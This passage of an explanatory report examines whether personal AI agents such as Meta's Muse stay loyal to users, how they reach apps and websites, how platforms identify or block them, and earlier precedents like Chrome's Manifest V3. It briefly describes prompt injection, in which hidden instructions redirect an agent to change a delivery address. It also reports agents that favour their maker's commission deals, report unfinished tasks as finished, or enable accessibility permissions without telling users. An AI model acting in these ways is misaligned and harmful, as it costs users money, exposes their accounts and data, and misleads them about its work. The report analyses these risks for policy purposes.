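# Whether personal AI agents can stay loyal to users when platforms control their interfaces

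## What loyalty means for a personal agent

A personal AI agent acts in apps and on websites for one user, at that user's request. It might compare flights, reorder groceries, move a dentist's appointment or answer an email. It runs on the same kind of large language model as a chatbot. But according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a chatbot answers and then waits for the user to write again, while an agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, using other software and sometimes paying with the user's stored card details.

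Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. Genasci Smith and colleagues list Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have put them into browsers and apps since early 2025. Meta released its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse books, buys and negotiates, and each user gets a virtual machine (a simulated computer), according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). It topped Apple's App Store later that month, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that Muse and Dots, a rival from OpenAI, have since reached the UK, where advertisers do not yet know how such agents will process their marketing.

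A personal agent works through websites and apps that other companies own. Some of those companies earn more when the user books a more expensive hotel, buys the store's own brand, or spends another half hour in the app. Whether the agent can still choose for the user depends on who controls its access to the task and on what choosing "for the user" means.

### The companies between the agent and the task

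When a user types a request for a kettle into a phone app, up to six kinds of company have a part in what happens next.

| Company | What it supplies | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The language model that interprets the request and picks each step | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Agent maker | The software around the model: its standing instructions, memory and tools | Meta (Muse), OpenAI (Dots) |
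| Operating system | The device's screen, permissions and links between apps | Apple (iOS), Google (Android) |
| App store | The route by which the agent gets onto the device | Apple, Google |
| Browser | The program that loads web pages | Google (Chrome), Apple (Safari) |
| App or website | The kettle, booking or message itself | Amazon, WhatsApp |

One company can fill several of these places, and Google fills all six. Meta makes Muse and also owns WhatsApp. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) lists WhatsApp, iOS, Android and the web as ways for British users to reach Muse. Someone who opens Muse on an iPhone depends on Apple's operating system and app store, and someone who writes to it in WhatsApp also depends on Meta's messaging service. Not every task involves the whole chain. An agent that works on a remote machine can load a shop's website without using the browser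 on the user's phone.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, 13 of them for business use, and found that almost all depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Staufer and colleagues also point out that a browser agent works inside sites whose owners may have no dealings with its maker and no way to agree terms with it. Most makers therefore control only the part of the system between the model and the website, and can vouch for the agent's conduct only there.

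### A definition

Loyalty means choosing and acting in the user's interests, within the law and the user's instructions, when someone else would gain from a different choice. If an agent buys a bad kettle and nobody gains more from that purchase than from another, the agent has made a mistake but has not been disloyal.

A similar definition appears in *User Agents* (2026), a note by the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web. The note covers any software that deals with websites on a person's behalf, from browsers to AI systems that carry out actions. The group holds that such software should put its user's interests above those of the company that built it and everyone else. The company may take money from the user or another party as long as the user still comes first. The note is not binding, and neither W3C nor its members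 have endorsed it.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies a stricter test. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict. Lange extends this reasoning to companies that tune an assistant towards retention or revenue. The two tests give different results when an agent's maker earns commissions but the agent happens to buy the best kettle anyway. The purchase is acceptable under the definition above, since nobody would have gained from a different one. Under Lange's test, the maker is still in breach if the commissions shaped how it built the agent. One advantage of the looser definition is that breaches of loyalty show up as losses to the user, which one can at least try to measure.

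### Competence, obedience, privacy and access

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees, which they classify as a case of an errant tool. They then give a hypothetical in which a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A better model would probably avoid the mistake with the eggs, but it would not help the second user, because that agent did what its company wanted.

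The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, makes the same distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" separately from the risk of errors, which it expects even faithful agents to make. Zhang, Lv and colleagues, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the phone maker Huawei, write in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) that "a more capable model is not a more benevolent model." They argue that greater capability makes a system better at whatever its owner rewards, so users may be worse off if the owner rewards retention and revenue.

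A company can make a bad deal for its users without being disloyal to them. Around 2012, browser makers feared that film companies would keep their films off the web, so they agreed to build in copy protection. Many people still think they gave away too much. W3C's architecture group treats this as a possible mistake, and as disloyalty only if the browser makers were not putting their users first. It is harder to tell a mistake from disloyalty when a company knows about a fault and does not fix it. Lange gives the example of an assistant trained on satisfaction scores, which track users' interests only roughly. This starts as a problem of competence, but it can become one of loyalty once the developer knows that the scores are misleading and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement.

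Loyalty concerns the choices an agent makes within the limits its user has set, so obedience alone is not enough. The user in Riedl and Desai's case asked for a price under $500 and got one. The agent broke no instruction, and the user, who never saw the $425 offer, has no reason to complain. An agent may also put others' instructions before its user's. The rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, as Riedl and Desai summarise them, rank the platform's instructions first, those of the developer building on it second, and the user's third. A model can follow that order perfectly and still obey a hidden instruction to favour one seller.

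Privacy is also distinct from loyalty, though less clearly. Constantin reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse out of advertising, but that promise doesn't cover how Muse ranks shops. Conversely, an agent could find its user the best offer and still leak her address. Privacy and loyalty overlap when an agent's maker profits from users' information. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which they consider disloyal even if the client loses nothing.

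Access is the practical ability of an agent to reach a service and act there for its user. Even a perfectly loyal agent cannot take up a cheap offer from a shop that blocks automated visitors. Amazon's own agents have about as much access as a shopping agent could use, but they may not be loyal. Its Buy for Me feature, introduced in April 2025, buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Alexa for Shopping, which took over that ability in May 2026, also draws on the user's full shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in its app and does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. This establishes a motive and an opportunity for disloyalty, but they report no case in which the agent tilted a choice. A draft US Senate bill addresses access and loyalty separately. According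 to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*, one part would require large platforms to admit outside agents, and another would impose a duty of care towards consumers who use a platform's own agent.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, begin with how intermediaries in general differ. Some are representatives, who act for one party, as a lawyer should, while others are go-betweens, who move back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance, how much value they take for themselves, and how far they shape the parties' dealings. A neutral intermediary carries whatever passes through it, while others determine what the parties can do with each other at all.

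Kapoor and colleagues see today's platforms as intermediaries that serve their own interests and set the terms for users. eBay, for example, detects and prohibits attempts by users to swap contact details and deal directly. A *platform agent* continues this arrangement, because a platform company, or a company that hopes to become one, controls it and builds it to act in the company's interests. An *agent advocate* acts only in the interests of the user who operates it. Kapoor and colleagues picture it running on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what it does.

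Being a representative does not by itself make anyone loyal. A lawyer with one client can still pad the bill, and a matchmaker can deal fairly with both sides. Similarly, the terms for the two kinds of agent combine who controls an agent with whom it serves, but in a particular purchase an agent may not favour whoever controls it. A platform's agent may well find the best train ticket if the platform has no stake in trains, while a start-up with no platform may depend on commissions. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the profit motive that pushes platforms towards self-serving agents will also affect the companies that build advocates, some of which may change course later. They treat the two types as ends of a continuum, and their proposals aim to move agents as far towards the advocate end as is safe. They concede that ensuring an agent is loyal to the person it acts for is "far from solved".

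They expected the first successful agents to be platform agents, because platform companies already had the users and the data, had billions invested in models to recoup, and could buy or obstruct smaller rivals. So far, they look right about ownership. Muse belongs to Meta, and Dots belongs to OpenAI, which they had already named as a company with ambitions to become a platform. Ownership is a reason to ask how each agent behaves when its owner's interests and the user's diverge, but it doesn't establish how the agent behaves.

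### Three ways to lose £7 on a kettle

A single purchase can combine several of these failures. The example below uses illustrative numbers and this report's own accounting, with price standing in for everything the user cares about.

A user values a certain kettle at £30, meaning she would pay up to that much for it. The best offer anywhere is £20, but the shop offering that price blocks her agent, and the best offer the agent can reach is £23. The page listing that offer steers the agent to another at £25. The agent's maker earns commission on an offer at £27, and the agent buys the kettle at that price.

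| Offer | Price | User's gain | Loss at this step | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best anywhere | £20 | £10 | | |
| Best the agent can reach | £23 | £7 | £3 | Blocked access |
| The one the page steers it to | £25 | £5 | £2 | Steering |
| The one its maker earns commission on | £27 | £3 | £2 | Maker's conflict of interest |

Her gain falls from £10 to £3. Ordinary errors, such as misreading a delivery charge or ordering the wrong model, would be a fourth loss, but the example assumes there are none. She may well be content, because she has the kettle she asked for at a price below what it was worth to her, and she has seen none of the other offers.

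Only the £2 spent on the commission is disloyalty in the strict sense. The £3 was lost because another company kept the agent out, and a more loyal agent would have lost it too. The £2 lost to steering is closer to a failure of competence, since an agent that could see past the page's design would not have lost it. Steering still differs from ordinary error, which favours no one in particular, because the page's designer arranged it and profits from it.

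The three losses have different causes and need different remedies. Recovering the £3 requires opening the shop to the agent, by agreement or by law. Preventing steering requires making the agent harder to mislead or changing the page. Ending the loss from the commission requires a remedy that binds the maker, such as another source of income, a legal duty or an outside check on how its agent ranks offers. Fixing one problem may achieve nothing while another remains. If the shop with the £20 kettle let the agent in, but the agent still favoured whichever offer paid its maker, it would go on buying at £27. If the maker gave up the commission instead, the user would save £2 at once, even with the shop still closed to her agent.

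## How agents act in apps and on websites, and who can stop them

The buyer in the kettle example lost £3 because the cheapest shop blocked her agent. How easily a shop can do that depends on how the agent reaches it. An agent may call a programming interface that the service provides, use actions that an app has registered with the phone, operate the phone's screen, work in the user's own browser, or run a browser on a remote machine. Many products combine these routes. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses interfaces that the top 200 apps have opened to it, and that Samsung is developing a fallback that reads and taps the screen.

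### APIs and the Model Context Protocol

An application programming interface (API) is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. An airline's API might take two airports and a date and return a list of flights with prices. The agent's developer must write code specific to that airline's API, usually after registering and receiving an access key.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, removes most of this custom work. A service runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software passes the list to the language model. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs, the server runs it, and the model receives the result before choosing its next step. If the task involves an account, the user normally signs in first and authorises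 the agent.

The service built this route and so can easily close it. It can revoke a key, drop a tool or limit requests, and a service can also choose never to run a server. Sacks reports that the Chinese mapping app Gaode Map and the office suite Feishu have adopted MCP, but that Meituan, which people in China use to book restaurants, does not support it. An agent could therefore use MCP to find the way to a restaurant but not to reserve a table through Meituan.

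Few online shops have so far adopted the protocols that let agents buy from them. Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 to let agents check out without filling in a web form. That May, the tracking firm Originality.ai found UCP files on 26 of more than three million websites, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Manil Uppal, who works on tools for shopping agents, says that using UCP on Shopify requires approval from Shopify and then from each merchant. A small agent maker may never get those approvals, even if the merchants don't object to agents.

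Failures on this route are often easy to notice because the server returns an error or the tool does not exist. A partial answer is harder to notice. If a shop's server returned ten kettles but left out the cheapest, the agent would have no sign of the omission unless it also checked the shop's website.

### Actions that an app registers with the phone

In structured integration, an app's developer offers agents a set of actions on the device, so the agents don't have to read the app's screen. Android's version is AppFunctions, which Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes as a local counterpart to MCP. The developer of a to-do app might write a function that creates a task from a title, a time and a place. A software library lists the function in a file, which Android indexes. When the user asks for a reminder to collect a parcel at work at five, the assistant finds the function in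 the index and calls it with the title, time and place. The app returns the new task or an error that explains what went wrong.

Developers decide which functions their apps offer, and Google decides which agents may call them. Android grants the necessary permission only to authorised system assistants, so an agent installed from a store can call only its own app's functions. An EU decision requires Google to open this route to rival assistants by August 2027. Developers also need Google's agreement, since they must currently apply to a preview programme to publish their functions to Gemini, Google's assistant.

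Apple's equivalent is App Intents, through which developers describe their apps' actions to the system. At a question session that Apple (2026) held during its June developer conference, an engineer said that to work with the new Siri in iOS 27, an app must also adopt one of Apple's schemas, which are templates for particular kinds of action, such as creating a calendar event. On Apple's developer forum, zulfishah, in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, asked what to do about actions that fit no schema. Another developer replied that the trails in Apple's own sample app for hikers match no schema, so a user cannot ask Siri to compare routes. At the question session, Apple's engineers suggested using more general schemas for searching an app or opening an item in it, and fixed phrases for an app's most important actions.

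An agent from another company has fewer ways to act across apps. One developer at the session asked whether an app could coordinate actions across other apps itself or had to go through Siri and Shortcuts. The engineers described Apple's own "system orchestrator" and a way for apps to exchange data, but no way for an outside agent to replace the orchestrator. European users cannot rely on Siri for this either. In its June 2026 press release *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple said it would not ship the new Siri on iPhones and iPads there with iOS 27, and blamed EU law.

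### Operating the phone's screen

Screen automation means operating an app by reading its screen and imitating taps and typing. The agent takes a screenshot, the model decides where to tap or what to type, and the operating system passes that input to the app. The cycle repeats until the order is in the basket or the message is ready to send. The app's developer does not have to build anything to support this. The agent needs permission to see other apps and send them input, which Android can grant in three main ways.

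The most powerful way for an agent to act in apps is through a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS. ByteDance's Doubao agent uses it on a phone that the manufacturer ZTE released in China in December 2025. Sacks describes it as a signature-level permission, which ByteDance could get only through its partnership with ZTE. The taps it produces look the same to an app as a person's taps, and Chinese banks said they could not tell the two apart. Several of China's largest apps blocked the phone within days.

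Independent developers could also build agents using Android's accessibility services, which can read the contents of other apps and press buttons in them. Android provides these services so that people with disabilities can use a phone through, for instance, a screen reader or a switch, but any app could ask the user to turn one on. Google's app store now forbids agents from using them. Its policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Fixed scripts are still allowed, as are tools built mainly for people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify as such a tool, even if it would help some users with motor impairments.

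When Google (2025) announced this wording, which took effect on 28 January 2026, it argued that such apps can change settings without permission and act without the user's knowledge. Sacks describes a Chinese study that supports this concern. It tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents switched on accessibility permissions without telling users and could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones left the permission on after the agent had finished hailing a ride. Banking malware uses the same accessibility interface, according to heise online's *Android 17*. In the second beta of Android 17, Google also blocked automation tools from using it on phones whose owners had turned on Advanced Protection, an optional security mode. However, heise online notes that Google threatened in 2017 to remove apps that misused the interface and apparently never did.

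Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a separate system for assistants that come preloaded on a phone. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The chosen apps then run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text. The user can take over at any point. Google's rules open the system to any assistant preloaded by the phone's manufacturer, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* found in July 2026 that only Google's own services had access in practice. Gemini's version, still in beta, books rides and orders food and groceries in selected apps. It works in English on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and on the Galaxy S26 in Korea.

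Developers who don't want agents operating their apps have some defences. Android lets them mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of ordinary screenshots. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) recommends this setting as a defence against malware. Another setting hides sensitive data from most accessibility services. Developers can also set their servers to refuse an order that looks automated.

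Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that Gemini may tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report an unfinished task as finished. It also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page, email or app to make the agent do something its user never asked for, such as changing a delivery address. Google holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

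### The user's own browser

An agent can also run inside the browser on the user's computer, either as an extension or as a built-in feature. One example is Perplexity's Comet, a browser whose shopping agent Amazon took action against in late 2025. The agent receives the user's instructions and the contents of the page, then clicks, scrolls and types. Because the user is already logged in, the site returns her own prices, order history and messages. The agent's requests reach the site's servers from her usual IP address, with her usual login.

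The browser's maker controls what extensions may do and can give its own agent more permissions. The website can still block automation it recognises, or forbid it in its terms. Google has begun a Chrome trial of WebMCP, a proposed standard that would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Agents would then have to guess less about what each button does, but the site would choose which tools to offer.

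The open logins that make this route useful also make it dangerous, because a hidden instruction on one page could lead the agent to act in an account the user has open elsewhere. The risk is greater with agents such as OpenClaw, which can run on a user's own computer and may also have access to her files and passwords. Sacks quotes the AI strategist Nate Jones, who sees no easy solution because an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and those permissions give attackers more to target.

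### A browser on a remote machine

Muse works from Meta's data centres. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it opens a browser on the user's virtual machine, loads pages and fills in forms. A second program on the same machine, called Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can log in with stored passwords that the model never sees, and it asks the user before it buys something or sends an email. It can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number for a single purchase. The user gets the finished task and a log of what Muse did.

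Apple and Google have little power over this route, because the browsing does not happen on the user's phone. Meta controls the machine that does the browsing, and the shop controls its own website. The shop may object to these agents. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for many websites, complains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that such agents act as intermediaries and hide the person behind the request. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the company argues that websites then bear the cost of disputed orders and of articles whose advertisements nobody sees.

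Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on the day it launched, found three ways it can pay. It can type card details into any shop's form, or use structured connections to Shopify or Stripe where the shop supports them. He expects most website operators to block agents that browse, which would leave only the structured connections. PPC Land, which reported his findings, considers form-filling the hardest method for merchants to deal with, because they cannot tell a customer's agent from a program that copies their catalogue.

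### Reliability and reach

A structured action does what its developer defined or returns an error. The developer also decides which actions to leave out. For example, a grocery app could offer agents a function for repeating an order but none for cancelling a subscription. An agent limited to those functions could spend the user's money but couldn't cancel her subscription, even though she could do so herself with a few taps.

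An agent that operates an app through its screen can in principle do anything the user can do there, including cancel. But it relies on a layout that designers made for people and may change without notice. It also takes in whatever the app displays, including a bank balance or a message from a friend who never agreed to share it. The Doubao phone sends an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step of a task that needs planning. One industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the company processes these images without storing them, but users have no obvious way to check this.

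Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* divides control in much the same way. It tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions or an MCP server, while the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. But a developer may be able to choose which method applies to all its users. Google states that Gemini's screen automation won't work on apps available as Connected Apps, and developers publish AppFunctions to Gemini through the Connected Apps programme. If Google applies that rule literally, a company could limit what Gemini can do in its app more effectively by offering a few functions than by offering none.

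| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who can close it | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API or MCP server | A tool's name and its inputs | Data or a completed action | The service | No suitable tool; no key; partial results |
| Actions registered with the phone | A function's name and its inputs | A result or an error | The app's developer; Google or Apple | No matching function or schema; no permission to call it |
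| Phone screen | The request and screenshots | Taps and text, then a finished task | Google; the manufacturer; the app, through its own checks | Wrong taps; changed layouts; hidden instructions; exposure of private data |
| User's own browser | The request, web pages and open logins | Clicks and text, then a finished task | The browser's maker; the website | Changed pages; hidden instructions that reach other accounts |
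| Browser on a remote machine | The request, web pages and stored logins | Clicks and text, then a finished task and a log | The website and its security provider; the agent's maker | Blocking as a bot; changed pages; hidden instructions |

### How a platform recognises an agent

Blocking an agent requires recognising it. The oldest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends with every request to identify itself. Any program can copy another's string (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Network addresses are not much more reliable, because cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them.

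A website can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. The file works only if the visitor's maker chooses to respect it. Shopify put warnings for agents in its merchants' files instead of a general ban, and separately requires a person to review any purchase an agent makes.

Many sites therefore judge visitors by their behaviour. Gradient's *why web authentication breaks for ai agents*, by an investor in companies that build browser agents, lists signals such as clicking speed, mouse movements, typing rhythm, and logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them. Security software combines such signals into a risk score, and the site may then present a puzzle or refuse the request. Most of these checks test whether the visitor is human, so they can block a legitimate shopping agent as well as a program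 that tests stolen cards, and they may miss an agent whose taps resemble a person's. Cloudflare argues that distinguishing humans from bots is becoming less useful because sites want some bots and don't want some humans.

Device attestation checks the device rather than the visitor's behavior, using a cryptographic statement about which software is running. On Android, an app can request one through Google's Play Integrity service. Google returns a signed verdict, which the app's server uses to check whether the app is genuine and whether the phone passes Google's checks. The developer can also ask for a warning if other apps on the phone could record or control the screen. The verdict does not establish whether a person or an agent pressed the button. A preloaded assistant on an approved phone could pass, while a user who has replaced her phone's operating system may fail even when she does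 everything by hand.

Play Integrity works for Android apps, not for websites in general. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing PACT, a protocol intended to confirm that web traffic is legitimate without tracking users.

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove who runs it. The agent's maker creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed place on its web domain. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes a pointer to the public one. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a stranger cannot pass as the agent by copying its name. Each signature has an expiry time, which limits how long anyone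 could reuse a stolen request.

Companies began using the system well before the standard was ready. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Amazon offers signing to companies that build agents on its cloud. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network address checks. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

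### What identification costs the user

A signature identifies an agent's maker, so a shop flooded with requests knows whom to complain to and can slow that agent without affecting others. The shop can also use the signature to refuse all of that agent's purchases with a single rule, even if the agent behaves well. Demand for such rules is likely to grow. Cloudflare reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that automated visitors account for more than half of the traffic to the sites it serves, and it offers site owners tools to admit, block or charge agents. Owners can also block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, so an agent might be able to reach a shop's checkout but not its reviews.

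Web Bot Auth by itself identifies the company behind an agent, not the user. This protects the user's privacy, but if one Muse user commits fraud, a shop that cannot tell users apart may block Muse altogether. Cloudflare's answer is a hashed user ID, a scrambled label that stands for one account behind a shared agent. According to Rijo, it lets a site act against one abusive user without shutting out the others. But if the label lasts long enough for a shop to stop a repeat offender, it may also let the shop recognise a returning customer who would rather shop anonymously, and perhaps adjust its offers to her.

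Someone must also decide which signed agents to trust. Agent Community, a blog for people who build agents, supports the signatures but objects that agent makers must apply to Cloudflare, which runs the approval process itself. Cloudflare has a reason to screen agents, since a fraudster can sign requests as easily as anyone else. But approval takes time and contacts that OpenAI and Google have and a new company may lack. A user who leaves a big company's agent because she doubts its loyalty could find that a shop's website blocks her new one, even though it has the same instructions and the same card.

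## What browsers, app stores and APIs did to earlier user-side software

Ad blockers, independent Twitter apps and alternative iPhone browsers served their users' interests on other companies' systems long before AI agents did. Some lost access when those companies changed an interface, a price or a contract. Others still have it, usually because their users can switch to another platform or a law protects that access.

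### Ad blockers and Chrome's Manifest V3

Most ad blockers are browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser. Every extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists what the extension may do. Google announced a new version of the manifest format, Manifest V3, in November 2018, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt. Google retired the old version almost eight years after that announcement.

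Under Manifest V2, Chrome paused each request a page made for an image, a script or an advertisement, and passed the details to the extension through an interface called webRequest. The extension's own code then cancelled, redirected or allowed the request, using any test its author could program. Under V3, an ad blocker instead uses declarativeNetRequest to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block requests to this advertising domain". Chrome does the matching, so the extension cannot apply a test that Google's rule format doesn't support.

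The limits on rules constrain ad blockers less than early critics feared. According to *Content filtering*, Google guarantees each extension 30,000 bundled rules and lets all of a user's extensions share another 300,000. EasyList, the list that most ad blockers use, has about 35,000 rules for network requests, so a single ad blocker has plenty of room. An ad blocker can also add up to 30,000 rules while running, but at most 5,000 of these can be riskier kinds, such as redirects. Google raised the original limits after ad blocker makers complained. V3 does not restrict a second technique, hiding parts of a page after it loads, which accounts for more than 40% of EasyList.

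Google gave privacy, security and speed as its reasons. Google's *chrome.declarativeNetRequest* explains that extensions can now change requests without seeing their content. But Google also sells advertising, and it already had a say in which ads Chrome users see. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) reports that Google co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body with no formal seats for consumer groups or the volunteers who maintain filter lists. Since 2019, Chrome has blocked ad formats for every user if the coalition rejects them.

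In November 2024, the Frankfurt researchers compared the V2 and V3 versions of four ad blockers (Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin) by visiting 114 ad-supported websites in Chrome ten times. The V2 and V3 groups differed by an average of 0.04 blocked advertisements per site (p = 0.92), and the difference in blocked trackers was not significant either. The V3 version of Stands blocked about six more trackers per site than its V2 version. But the V3 blockers left more empty boxes where advertisements had been.

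This is good evidence that V3 did not wreck ordinary ad blocking. It is weaker evidence about the hardest cases, because the researchers excluded websites that try to detect ad blockers, where flexible code should matter most. Gamba and colleagues cite estimates that 6–7% of high-traffic sites have used such detection. The result also depends on a lot of work by ad blocker developers. In *uBlock Origin is forever disabled in Chrome*, AdGuard, one of those developers, describes the remaining trade-offs as subtle to most users but noticeable to experts.

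Google stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, began disabling existing ones in the main version of Chrome in October 2024, and by July 2025 no longer let users turn them back on (Google, *Manifest V2 support timeline*). A hidden setting kept them working for some people until Chrome 150, which Google scheduled for June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. Google removed the last V2 extensions from its store on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider reports that they included uBlock Origin, which had more than 34 million Chrome users two years earlier. Microsoft began moving Edge users off V2 the same month (Microsoft, 2026).

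### The security case against broad permissions

A browser extension that can read every page can read a user's bank statements, and its developer can sell it to someone else. The Great Suspender, a popular extension for saving memory, became malicious after its developer sold it and the new owner issued an update. Users had approved its permissions years earlier, when the original developer still owned it.

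*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) examined 5,551 extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. It found that 154 of them, nearly 3%, were malicious and had not been reported. Some malicious extensions in the paper's wider collection posed as search tools for Claude or Perplexity and diverted what users typed. The paper also cites an industry analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, which found that 51% asked for excessive access. An extension can also work against its user without being malware, as the accusations against the coupon finder Honey suggest.

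V3 addresses some of this. It bans extensions from running code downloaded after installation, so the store's reviewers can inspect everything an extension will run. It also lets an ad blocker work with much less access. The Chrome Web Store's *uBlock Origin Lite* describes the V3 successor to uBlock Origin as "permission-less", since Chrome itself applies the blocking rules. Its users no longer have to trust the developer with their browsing.

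But Seetharam and colleagues found that attackers adapted by using Manifest V3's own features to steal data and redirect traffic. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) tested older malicious extensions under the new format and found that 290, or 56%, could work with one added declaration in the manifest.

It is also unclear why Google had to take blocking webRequest away from ad blockers to improve security. Firefox supports V3 and still offers the blocking version. Chrome still lets extensions with the right permissions watch requests through webRequest, and Google's guide suggests using what they observe to write rules that block similar requests later. These extensions can see as much as before, but they can't stop the first request. Google also kept blocking webRequest for extensions installed by an employer or school, on the grounds that they deserve more trust, but individuals can't grant the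 same access to extensions they choose themselves.

### Apple's WebKit rule

For more than 16 years, Apple's App Store rules have required every iPhone browser to run on WebKit, the engine that loads and displays pages in Safari. On a Mac or an Android phone, Firefox uses Mozilla's own engine, Gecko, and can run extensions such as uBlock Origin. On an iPhone, Firefox has its own menu and defaults, but Apple decides what the engine can do. *iOS 瀏覽器引擎在歐盟與日本的開放條件與爭議* (2026) gives the more serious example of Tor Browser, which people use to hide their location and identity. Tor Browser is built on Gecko, and its iPhone counterpart, Onion Browser, cannot offer the same protection because of WebKit.

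Apple cites security as its reason for restricting other browser engines. Its *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* says that engines are among the most common targets for attackers because they constantly process untrusted content while handling sensitive data. This is true, and a second engine would give attackers more code to probe. Apple also has money at stake. Open Web Advocacy's *How Apple's key tactic could prevent Japan's Smartphone Act from improving browser* argues that stronger engines would allow web apps to compete with Apple's App Store. The group campaigns for that competition, but Apple itself describes the web as the alternative for developers who dislike its store.

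The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other browser engines since 7 March 2024, and a similar Japanese law took full effect on 18 December 2025. Apple responded by setting conditions for these engines. In Japan, an engine must pass 90% of a standard set of web tests and 80% of a set of JavaScript tests, block cross-site cookies by default, and use memory-safe programming methods for code that handles web content. Its developer must also promise prompt security fixes. These conditions are reasonably consistent with Apple's stated reason for banning other engines.

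Another condition is harder to connect with security. Browser makers cannot switch existing users to the new engine through an update. They have to publish a separate app, only in the EU and Japan, and persuade people to install it. Mozilla would have to release a second Firefox, and users would have to move their bookmarks and passwords to it themselves. Cubbins (2026), in *Mozilla refuses to build an EU-only Gecko*, reports that Mozilla has declined to do this and wants one set of rules worldwide. In 2025, when asked about the lack of rival engines, an Apple lawyer said that Google and Mozilla "have chosen not to do so".

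Apple has made some concessions, such as allowing one app to contain both WebKit and another engine and letting browser makers test their engines outside the EU. But Mozilla said that no developer had launched a non-WebKit browser on iOS by 20 November 2026, more than two and a half years after the EU rule took effect, according to *Conditions and disputes over alternative browser engines on iOS* (2026). Three days later, Open Web Advocacy published an open letter in *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS* (2026) asking the European Commission to begin enforcement. The Commission replied that it was in talks with Apple but did not say whether it would open proceedings, according to *Apple's conditions for other iOS browser engines in the EU* (2026).

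### Twitter and Reddit in 2023

Tweetbot and Twitterrific were independent apps for reading and writing on Twitter. Many people preferred them because they showed posts in chronological order and carried no Twitter ads. Both used Twitter's API, with keys that Twitter issued. On 12 January 2023 the keys stopped working. Five days later Twitter said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", without saying which. On 19 January it added a rule to its developer agreement that forbade apps from imitating or replacing its own.

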